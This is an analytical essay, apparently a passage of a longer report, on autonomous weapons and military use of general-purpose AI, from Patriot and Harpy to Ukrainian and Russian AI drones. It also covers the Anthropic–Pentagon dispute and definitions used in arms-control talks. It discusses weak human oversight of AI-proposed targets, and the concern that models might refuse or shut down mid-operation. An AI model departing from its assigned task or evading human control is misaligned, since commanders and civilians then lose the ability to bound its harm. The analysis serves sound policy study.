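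In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. Even a very reliable classifier will kill somebody given enough chances, and the board pointed out that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, since there were 60 units in the region and friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights.

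### Harpy and Kargu-2

The Israeli Harpy is the real counterpart of the radar-hunting drone in the valley. Its users load the radar signals they want it to look for, choose where it will search, and launch it from a lorry. According to Scharre, it can fly for about two and a half hours and has a range of up to 500 kilometres. The original version has no radio link to the people who launched it, so they can't watch what it does or call it back.

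The Harpy has the largest search area of any weapon discussed here, and it dates from around the end of the Cold War. Its target profile is also one of the most exact, since few things other than an air-defence radar transmit like one. Any software changes happen in a workshop. When China sent some of its Harpys back to Israel around 2004, the United States objected because it believed Israel planned to upgrade them. Very little public information exists about how accurately the Harpy has chosen its targets in combat.

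In a long report published in March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down the retreating forces of Khalifa Haftar, a Libyan commander. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter with a warhead, made by the Turkish company STM. According to the panel, the weapons' users had programmed them to attack without a data link, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Because of this passage, many people believe that the first autonomous killing took place in Libya in 2020 and that the weapon was a Kargu-2.

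The passage says only that the weapons had been set up so that they could attack autonomously. It doesn't say that any did, or that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The panel documented Kargu-2s in Libya, a breach of the arms embargo it was monitoring, but offered no evidence about how the software had behaved. STM had advertised the drone's machine learning and autonomous operation. Once the story spread, the company's chief executive said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Both statements served the company's interests when it made them. The case is therefore a poor basis for any conclusion about autonomy.

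### Drones that finish an attack alone

The most common autonomy in the war in Ukraine is much more limited. A pilot flies a small drone towards the front by camera and marks a vehicle or a dugout on the screen. Software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone into the target, which typically takes a few seconds. This helps a great deal because jamming gets stronger as a drone approaches its target, and a pilot who loses the picture 300 metres away would otherwise usually lose the drone too. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this autonomy could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

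The American definition classes this as semi-autonomous because a person picks the particular object. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an exiled Russian news outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation, says that until this summer both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only in this way. The software typically fails by losing the object behind smoke or a tree and locking on to something beside it. If jamming has cut the link by then, the pilot can't correct the error, but the drone is a few seconds from impact and can't go far.

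Both armies are trying to go further. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026), an October article in the Ukrainian online newspaper LB.ua, reported growing use of drones with AI and suggested that jamming may stop working against them.

### "Everything it sees"

Ukraine may have tested a far looser task in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator Mode". According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the people who launched them had no video or other connection to them. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found what he described as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

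A target profile of "everything" hardly limits what a weapon can attack. This task was kept fixed by the drones' battery life and by the choice of a stretch of front line where the Ukrainians expected to find only Russian soldiers. The drones would apparently have targeted a farmer or a Ukrainian patrol there too.

The story rests on Kokhanovskyy's word alone, and he has an interest in it. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which adds "if true", notes that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. Nobody watched the attack, so nobody can say what the drones recognised or flew past. Kokhanovskyy's team inferred the cause of these deaths from what was lying in the fields later, but soldiers were dying there from many causes in 2024.

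Ukraine has reported no second attack of this kind. One academic whom New Scientist consulted concluded that the test must have shown that keeping people involved is more effective. That would explain the lack of a second attack, but the ban would explain it equally well.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is much more evidence about the Russian drone that killed three people beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The New York Times published an investigation on August 24 that relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap type that resembles a large model aeroplane.

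On July 1, InternetUA's *"Це поганий знак"* (2026) ("This is a bad sign") reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had described a Russian Molniya drone that attacked a Ukrainian site. He said it carried only a camera and a computer, with no antenna through which anyone could control it. He had seen the same arrangement in an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, which he believed Russia was using to train a neural network. Two days later, 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) reported him as saying that Russia was now using such Molniyas "en masse" around Zaporizhzhia, and that drone detectors, which mostly pick up radio signals, did not work against them.

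"En masse" is probably too strong. sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) cites Ukrainian units that shot down some of these drones in late June. The units described launches of up to ten drones, which is very few in a war where both sides use millions.

An operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. On the way, it compared its camera view with stored images of the terrain to stay on course without a radio link. Near the station, it was supposed to look for propane tanks, a type of object it had learned to recognise, and dive on one. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone instead failed to get round a building near the station and exploded next to it.

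Times reporters saw the wreckage of two Molniyas from the attack that had failed to explode and photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that Nvidia doesn't sell the module in Russia but resellers do. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed people, so the public has only the investigators' word that it was built the same way.

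A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but that would also be true of a drone flying blindly to set coordinates. A Jetson doesn't prove much either, because it might be used only for navigation. Ukraine's military intelligence found one in August in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, and nobody has shown that the missile chooses targets. The best evidence that the Molniya chose targets is its software. According to Ukrainian officials, the module was unencrypted, and its code listed the kinds of object that the drone was trained to recognise and attack. Only the Ukrainian side has described that list, and it has an obvious interest in how people see Russian weapons. Still, the account is specific, and nothing in the published evidence contradicts it.

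The fatal flight is weak evidence about machines choosing targets, because the drone hit a building before it reached any tank. If the Ukrainian reading of the code is right, we know what the drone would have looked for, but not whether it had found a tank. Bondar's claim was also narrower than most headlines. She called the flight the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians.

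The drone may not even have been autonomous by the American definition, a doubt Sparrow raised. If the operators knew of particular tanks at that petrol station and meant to hit them, the drone resembles a homing munition fired at a formation of tanks that someone has already spotted. If they only assumed that a petrol station would have tanks, the software selected the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz takes the second view, arguing that developers show such a system what a category of target looks like but never the actual object it will attack.

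Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in July that Ukrainian forces were also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, so far without reported deaths. In September, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) described a Swedish drone that had successfully selected its own target, using a map that people had drawn for it. The same month, The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reported that a Russian group had been using an AI coding tool to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm. In mid-November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz still named only Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia as places where such machines had killed people.

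### The answers compared

The table gives the five answers for each weapon. The rows for the Kargu-2, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia depend on claims that outsiders haven't been able to fully check.

| Weapon | Who sets the target profile | Area | Running time | Recall | Does its software change in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Designers and crew: fast objects approaching the ship | About 1.5 km around the ship | As long as the crew leaves it on | Crew can stop it | No, engineers update it |
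| Patriot (2003) | Designers and crew: flight paths typical of a threat | Tens of kilometres around the battery | As long as the crew leaves it on | Crew can stop it before it fires | No, engineers update it |
| Harpy | Users load a list of radar signals | Up to 500 km away | About 2.5 hours | No | No, users reload it before launch |
| Kargu-2 | The operator picks the object (maker), or the users program it in advance (UN panel) | A few kilometres | About 30 minutes | Yes (maker), or no link needed (UN panel) | Unknown |
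| Last-stage guidance in Ukraine | The pilot picks the object | The last few hundred metres | Seconds | Only while the link works | No, makers update it often |
| Bakhmut test (2024) | Makers and users: "everything" | A chosen stretch of the front | One flight | No | Unknown |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia (2026) | Developers train it on types of object, operators choose the site | Around one petrol station | One flight | No | No sign of it, though developers can retrain it between flights |

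The first premise holds in every row where the facts are reasonably clear. People chose the kind of target, the place and the time, though sometimes they limited the time only through the size of the battery or fuel tank. Some of these choices were much more precise than others.

The target profile has loosened most. Someone who loads a Harpy can read its list of target signals. The Molniya's developers apparently had a list too, but an entry such as "propane tank" means whatever a neural network has learned from pictures of propane tanks, and no one can find that out by reading the code. At Bakhmut, if Kokhanovskyy is right, the makers more or less dropped the target description.

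The Harpy could never be recalled after launch, so the ability to recall weapons has declined less steadily than the news suggests. A Molniya without an antenna is new because it flies into a city and searches for an object that civilians stand next to every day.

The areas these weapons search have, if anything, become smaller. The Harpy can search a region, while the Molniya's area was one petrol station. An army that can't describe a target precisely can compensate by choosing a place where most things are worth hitting, but the safety of everyone outside that place then depends on the drone's navigation. A drone that attacks everything it sees would be lethal wherever it ended up, whereas people without an air-defence radar are still fairly safe from a Harpy that strays 20 kilometres off course.

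Jamming makes this worse because it forces drones to navigate without satellites. A Molniya that recognises its location by comparing pictures can mistake one suburb for another, just as it can mistake a water heater for a propane tank. Its two main limits, on where it attacks and what it attacks, would then both depend on image recognition. There is no public evidence that an autonomous drone has attacked the wrong district in this way, but one should expect this failure from the design.

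The limit on the software has held best, and it matters most for existential risk. None of these weapons is known to have altered its own profile, area or deadline. Developers normally freeze a network before they install it in a drone. The network can then respond to a scene in a way nobody expected, but it doesn't learn from the scene, and the drone flies with the same software until someone replaces it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that machine-learning systems "adapt in real time" and exploit opportunities that their designers did not foresee. For the second point he cites an OpenAI experiment in which simulated players of hide-and-seek discovered tricks that nobody had planned, such as riding on top of a box to get over a wall. But those players discovered the tricks over hundreds of millions of games, while the researchers' training program kept adjusting their networks.

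If Beskrestnov is right about the V2U, Russia trains the drone's networks on what earlier drones recorded, so the fleet learns even though no single drone does. Developers currently carry out this retraining and can inspect the result. If an army automated it, so that each night's flights changed the next night's target profile without anyone checking, people would have set the task only for the first night.

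### Errors and departures

A weapon makes an error within its task when it carries out the task people set it but gets something wrong. It departs from the task when it attacks something for a reason people didn't give it, or gets round one of its limits. Every documented failure above is an error within the task. The El Paso's gun fired at a falling object because it was built to fire at objects coming towards the ship. The Patriots fired because their software had reported missiles. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was heading for the right petrol station but flew badly.

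A clean record is stronger evidence when people were watching the weapon. Phalanx guns have run for more than four decades next to crews who would have noticed if one had begun attacking things outside its task, so their record is some evidence that their tasks stay fixed. The record of drones that fly without a communications link is much weaker evidence, because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, no one can verify what such a drone saw or aimed at, even afterwards. If one of the ten quadcopters at Bakhmut had done something bizarre, Kokhanovskyy's team might never have found out.

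Errors can still kill on a large scale. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people with two missiles. A Patriot battery that misclassified an airliner, as one did the Tornado, could do the same. Every drone with the same faulty profile will also make the same mistake in the same conditions, whereas if a soldier misreads a map, others in the unit may notice.

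The total has a ceiling, however, because each error uses something up. A Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute and holds 1,550, so it is empty after about 20 seconds and sailors have to reload it. Suppose an army launches *n* drones a day with a shared fault, a fraction *e* of them attack the wrong thing, each such attack kills *k* people, and *t* days pass before somebody notices and stops the launches. The number of deaths is

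*n* × *e* × *k* × *t*

With 1,000 launches a day, a 5% error rate, two deaths per error and a three-day delay, 300 people would die. With 100,000 launches a day, a month's delay, and the same error rate and deaths per error, 300,000 would die. That launch rate is about eight times the rate at which Ukraine planned to buy small attack drones in 2025.

The second figure is horrifying, and it is limited only because people would stop launching the drones. For the fault to keep killing for a month, they would have to go on building, arming and sending drones despite reports of what the drones were doing. An army that didn't care could do this, but its indifference would then be a bigger problem than the error. The limit also depends on what the weapon controls. A system connected to nuclear missiles, as the Soviet Perimeter was, could exceed it with a single mistake while still carrying out its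 assigned task.

### Evidence that would count against the premise

Some failures would be hard to describe as bounded errors. A fault could spread, so that working drones began to misbehave after exchanging data with a faulty one. Halting launches of the faulty batch would then no longer be enough. A weapon could also keep attacking after its time limit, or outside its permitted area even though its navigation system had located it correctly.

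A change in a weapon's stored limits between launch and recovery would be stronger evidence, provided that investigators could rule out that the enemy or the crew's own technicians had made it. Attacks that helped the mission but were hard to explain as recognition errors would also be stronger evidence. An example would be several drones trained to recognise propane tanks diving on the jammer that had been disrupting them. A jammer on a lorry looks nothing like a propane tank, and destroying it would help the mission. One such strike might be a fluke, since neural networks make some very odd mistakes, but five would suggest that the software represented obstacles to its task. The munitions described here have shown no sign of doing this.

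To find out, someone has to recover the weapon's computer and read its data. The Ukrainians could compare what the Molniya was looking for with what it hit because its developers had left the module unencrypted, which they are unlikely to do again.

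## How far general-purpose AI has entered lethal systems

The computer in the Molniya drone could apparently recognise a propane tank but could not have read an order to attack one. General-purpose models can read such orders, and armed forces already use them for much of the work that comes before an attack. The table distinguishes four roles such a model could play in an attack on the radars in the valley.

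| Role | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing intelligence and proposing targets | Reading a week of intercepted signals and listing likely radar sites | In use |
| Planning operations | Drafting an air campaign that begins with those radars | In use to help staff officers, with more ambitious systems in trials |
| Turning a commander's words into orders for drones | Converting "search the valley until dawn" into routes for 20 drones | In trials |
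| Deciding on an attack | Judging from a camera picture whether to dive | Demonstrated by a company |

### Proposing targets

Anthropic's chief executive described the American military's use of the company's general-purpose model, Claude, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The uses he listed included intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. A company may exaggerate its importance to a customer, but Amodei also said the department was threatening to use emergency powers to get Claude without its restrictions, which it would be unlikely to do for a model it didn't use.

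Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the news agency AFP that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in this year's war against Iran. According to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, he gave this as an example of AI's expanding use in generating targets, but he didn't name the software. The Washington Post reported in March that Claude had suggested targets and ranked them by importance inside Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that combines many kinds of intelligence.

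People still approved the targets. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, asked AFP how anyone can ensure that the person approving a target is exercising judgment and not just acting as a rubber stamp. Answering that would require knowing how long the officers spent on each target and what they looked at. The number of targets isn't enough, because a large headquarters could staff either a short or a long review. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, which 21 officers could manage in one eight-hour shift. Spending two hours on each would take 250 officers.

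There are reasons to worry that human approval is a weak safeguard. In a 2024 experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, people in a simulation decided whether to kill suspected enemies, and often changed their minds when a robot disagreed, even though its advice was random. In Gaza, Israel used software called Lavender to score people on how likely they were to be militants. Officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The army replied that Lavender was only a database and that analysts checked each target independently. Lavender was a narrow system, so general-purpose AI did not create the problem of cursory human review, but a model that can write a persuasive paragraph about each target could easily make it worse.

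China has worked on similar tools. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatBIT, a Chinese military language model, among command and targeting systems that developers had demonstrated by 2024. Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, Meta's downloadable language model. The paper's list is two years old and relies on public information, which is thin for China.

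### Planning operations

Most of the Pentagon's use of general-purpose models probably has nothing to do with weapons. According to Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, GenAI.mil, the department's general portal for these models, had 1.5 million daily users by June, up from 80,000 at its launch in December. That is about half the department's workforce, and few of these users plan air strikes. The portal began with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

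Planning operations is a smaller and more secret use of AI. Amodei's statement is good evidence that staff officers use Claude for this on classified networks. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, also hired Scale AI for Thunderforge, a project in which AI agents help headquarters draft campaign plans and test them in simulations.

In this role the model writes a plan, which officers can amend or reject. For the valley, it might propose striking the radars first, then sending in transport aircraft, with four fighters in reserve. A mistake reaches the battlefield only if the officers miss it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that they will, because people tend to trust a system that sounds fluent and authoritative, especially when time is short.

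### Turning words into orders for drones

On January 13, 2026, DIU announced a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles (DIU, 2026). Companies compete in increasingly difficult "sprints" and are eliminated if they fail one. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026), the aim is to let any member of the armed forces give the orders in plain English, instead of having a specially trained pilot steer each machine.

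Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI entered a Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms, although Musk had signed a 2017 open letter warning the United Nations about autonomous weapons (The Decoder, *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*). OpenAI joined in a supporting role. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Ventures into Military Tech with Drone Control Challenge*, says it is working with two of the chosen defence companies and only converting spoken commands.

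The contest was supposed to take six months. Ten months after its launch, the department reported progress but named no winners, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department said it would publish the results when the contest was complete, so the technology is still in trials.

Suppose a commander says, "Search the valley for air-defence radars until dawn. Stay 500 metres away from the clinic, and keep four drones back." A language model could put the target type, area, deadline and two restrictions into a standard format. Ordinary software could then check that nothing was missing, divide the valley among 16 drones and show their routes on a map for the commander to confirm. The model would only restate his order, and he could check every limit against what he had said.

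Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the organisations running the contest, wants more than this. In DIU's announcement, he said commanders should be able to use plain language to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Constraints and timing fit the example above. But a desired effect might be "no working air defences in the valley by dawn", and the software would then have to choose the targets itself, which goes beyond translating an order.

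Donovan also said that the human, as the "ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. DroneDJ (2026) reports that people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg it would be critical to restrict generative AI to translating and keep humans firmly in the loop. These limits are sensible, but it will be hard to restrict software to translation if it accepts orders stated as desired effects.

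Other systems use these pieces separately. Palantir's marketing videos show a user telling a language model to "task the MQ9 to capture footage of this area", according to an excerpt from Christopher Summerfield's book *These Strange New Minds* in Literary Hub. The MQ-9 is a large surveillance drone that can also carry missiles, though in this example it only films. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that soldiers in Ukraine had used software from the company Swarmer to coordinate small groups of drones in more than 100 operations. People set the target, and the software worked out which drone should go when, without needing a language model. But these were small groups, and TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* calls true military swarming largely unproven in combat.

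### Deciding on an attack

In February 2026 Wired described a demonstration by Scout AI, a Californian start-up, at a military base. An operator typed an order to send out a ground vehicle and use two drones to destroy a blue truck near an airfield. A language model with over 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) interpreted the order and passed instructions to models about a tenth of that size running on the vehicles. The drones found the truck, and one blew it up.

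The company had chosen the place, the truck and the order, so we can't infer from the demonstration how often the system would fail against an enemy who hides his trucks. It does show that someone has put general-purpose models at every level between a written order and an explosion. But the task was still almost completely fixed, because a person had specified one truck, where to look for it and what to do to it.

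The autonomous weapons that have reportedly killed people in Ukraine seem to have relied on narrow image recognition, and some of the most frightening products on sale seem to rely on it too. An advertisement for Lanius, a drone from the Israeli company Elbit, shows a swarm flying up stairwells and exploding beside gunmen. Summerfield writes that, as far as outsiders know, the drone doesn't contain a language model.

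### Why large models mostly stay off small drones

A model has to fit into the drone's memory. At four bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 5 gigabytes. One with a trillion parameters, the size of some of the largest downloadable models, needs 500. A mid-range version of the Jetson Orin, the computer in the Molniyas, has 16 gigabytes. That is plenty for the smaller model, but the larger one would need more than 30 of these computers.

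Speed is also a problem. A typical model of this kind reads all its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The Orin can read about 100 gigabytes a second, so a 5-gigabyte model can produce at most 20 tokens a second. A 60-token decision would take at least three seconds, during which a drone travelling at 90 km/h covers 75 metres. A small recognition network can check dozens of camera images in that time.

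A larger model could run in a data centre and send its decisions to the drone by radio. That adds delay, and near the front the enemy will probably jam the link when the drone needs it.

Amodei's main objection was that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain one reason, which researchers call brittleness. A model's performance can drop sharply when conditions differ from those in its training, even in ways that a person would consider irrelevant. In their example, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, and as they repeatedly adjust it to do well in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics. Language models also gave inconsistent answers in simulated nuclear crises, which is another reason to doubt their reliability.

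A model that translates 99% of orders correctly and handles 200 orders in a night will get about two wrong, and has only a 13% chance of making no mistakes. Human radio operators mishear orders too. A commander who could check each order on a map before the drones leave would catch many of the errors, but this would not help with a decision that a drone makes alone, three seconds from its target.

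Models have improved a great deal since Amodei wrote, and chips will improve too, so these limits are temporary. Memory and speed limits will probably be easier to overcome than deception, because an enemy will keep adapting as the models get better.

### Too few operators

Commanders can't spare enough soldiers to follow the Ukrainian practice of assigning one to fly each drone. Defense One (2026) describes this as the larger problem behind the orchestrator contest. Putting one operator in charge of 100 drones solves it only if the drones rarely need his input. If each needed approval once a minute, he would have 0.6 seconds per decision. That workload would soon lead someone to propose letting the software approve the easy cases.

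Jamming cuts a drone off from any large model in a data centre, but also from its pilot, which makes armies want more capable software on board. Fear of rivals adds to this demand. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese state arms company Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and could carry out support missions by itself.

The United States is also creating a command to spread these machines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and a November 30 memo says it should begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission covers large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, most of which could use narrow AI or be remotely piloted. But a headquarters with a four-star commander and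 its own career paths for robotics specialists will have a strong incentive to look for ways to command more drones with fewer people.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's contracts did not cover mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defines as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". By February 2026 the Pentagon was insisting that companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused.

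Amodei did not object to such weapons on principle. He called the partially autonomous ones in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He objected that today's models were too unreliable and that proper safeguards didn't exist. He had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but it hadn't accepted. Reliable models and proper safeguards would remove Anthropic's stated reasons for refusing.

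The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He presumably meant weapons without human oversight, since American warships have carried autonomous guns for decades. Anthropic replied that the contract wording it had received "made virtually no progress" on preventing the use of AI for either purpose, Fortune (2026) reported. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the US military personally, according to a second Fortune article (2026).

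Apart from the insults, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses a company's technology. Michael saw Anthropic's terms much as he would a missile manufacturer choosing which wars its missiles could be used in, which a government wouldn't allow. Amodei answered that military decisions belong to the department and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But if the Pentagon had no plans for autonomous weapons, accepting the restriction would have limited it very little at the time.

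In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation on August 27 as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

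The appeals court majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The usual fear about these weapons is the opposite, that nobody will be able to stop them. Both fears are reasonable, because an army needs a model that stops when its commanders say so and at no other time, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

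On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon the day after Amodei's statement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, one of which bars using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The company says it has stronger protections than Anthropic had, including its own safety software, cleared staff who monitor the work, and the right to end the contract if the government breaks it.

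The contract is looser than the red line. It bars the model from controlling autonomous weapons by itself only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". American policy does not require a human in the loop, and this clause forbids nothing where no rule requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement holds the department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. That would keep the ongoing revision of the department's autonomy policy from weakening the standard, but the standard was already fairly permissive.

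OpenAI relies more heavily on a technical argument. Its models run only in the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge deployment", meaning a model on the weapon itself. This is a good argument about the last seconds of an attack, because of the delay and jamming described above, but it doesn't cover what happens before launch. A model in a data centre could write the target profile, area and deadline for 1,000 drones, send them over a secure network and have no further part in the attack. The drones would be fully autonomous without any OpenAI software on board. OpenAI's monitoring might well catch this, and its red line would forbid it, but keeping the model in the cloud would not prevent it.

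Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for classified work. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026) ("Google and the US Department of Defense reach AI cooperation"), citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, says the deal covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The details were not public, so it isn't clear whether the exclusion is as conditional as OpenAI's. Journalists sometimes have to go to court for such details, as The Intercept did for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

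On May 1 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Two researchers have since left Google DeepMind, including Alex Turner, lead author of the 2021 theorem about power-seeking. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he fought the deal from inside and that powerful people and institutions broke their ethical promises under pressure.

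Company policies are therefore a weak obstacle to putting these models in charge of weapons. The Pentagon has shown that it can change suppliers, and an army that dislikes every supplier's terms can download an open-weight model and run it without a supplier.

### Defining the weapons by what they do

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that labels such as "fully autonomous" and "human in the loop" describe these systems poorly, because the same munition may need a person's approval on one mission and not on the next. They propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria, and they call such systems AI-LAWS (AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems). First, the system must depend on machine learning in a way that introduces risks such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar places. Second, the machine learning must contribute to a decision about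 lethal force, or to advice about one, with at least some autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

| System | Needs machine learning? | Contributes to decisions about force? | AI-LAWS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun | No | Yes | No |
| Original Harpy | No | Yes | No |
| Molniya, if the Ukrainian account is right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lavender | Yes | Yes, by advising | Yes |
| Claude proposing targets in Maven | Yes | Yes, by advising | Yes |
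| A chatbot that drafts staff emails | Yes | No | No |

The definition has two advantages over the American one. It includes software that only advises, which is where general-purpose models have gone furthest, and it excludes simple machines like the Harpy, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider predictable and already covered by earlier rules. But it uses the word "weapon" very loosely, since Lavender can't hurt anyone unless a person acts on its output.

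However, it puts the Molniya and Claude in the same category. That makes sense if the worry is reliability, because both can mistake one thing for another. But the category doesn't help to determine whether a task is fixed. The Molniya's task was to find propane tanks at one petrol station, whereas a model like Claude could help to decide that petrol stations were worth attacking. To separate them, one would also have to ask who or what writes the list of targets.

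### Where the fixed task would end

A weapon has a fixed task if people choose what kind of thing it attacks, where and for how long. Putting a general-purpose model on a drone to make the final decision would not necessarily change that. In Scout AI's demonstration, such models controlled the drones, but the task was still limited to one blue truck. The task also stays fixed when a model proposes targets or plans operations, provided that officers really choose among the proposals. The less time they spend on each target, the less they are really choosing, and at 20 seconds their approval is close to a formality.

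The fixed-task description would no longer hold if the software that turns a commander's words into orders for drones received only a desired effect, wrote the target list itself and sent it to the drones without anyone approving it. Every drone would still operate within its limits, but those limits would have been set by a general-purpose model.

This would require no new hardware on the drones and would avoid the problems of memory, delay and jamming, because the model would finish its work before launch. Reliability would remain a problem, and a commander might not notice a bad target list until the drones had acted on it. A requirement that the commander approve a list of, say, 12 targets before takeoff could be all that separates a translator from a system that sets the tasks. Checking the list properly might take half an hour, but Donovan has said that he wants "increased speed and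 tempo".

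## Whether rules can keep weapons to fixed tasks

If autonomous weapons are safe because people fix their tasks, something has to keep people doing so. An army could give its drones a looser target profile at any time, or let a language model write one. The obvious restraint is a law, which diplomats have been discussing in Geneva since 2014.

### Definitions that leave existing weapons out

In 2018, China gave the Geneva experts a paper listing five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon must be lethal, work without human control for the whole task, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn from its surroundings so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected. China said the same month that it would support a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them.

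No known weapon has all five characteristics. Nobody can recall a Harpy, for example, but it doesn't learn. A government that built a learning weapon could keep it outside the definition by adding an off switch.

The older British definition, which required a system to understand "higher level intent and direction", had a similar effect. The government promised that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, which was easy to keep to under this definition. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments.

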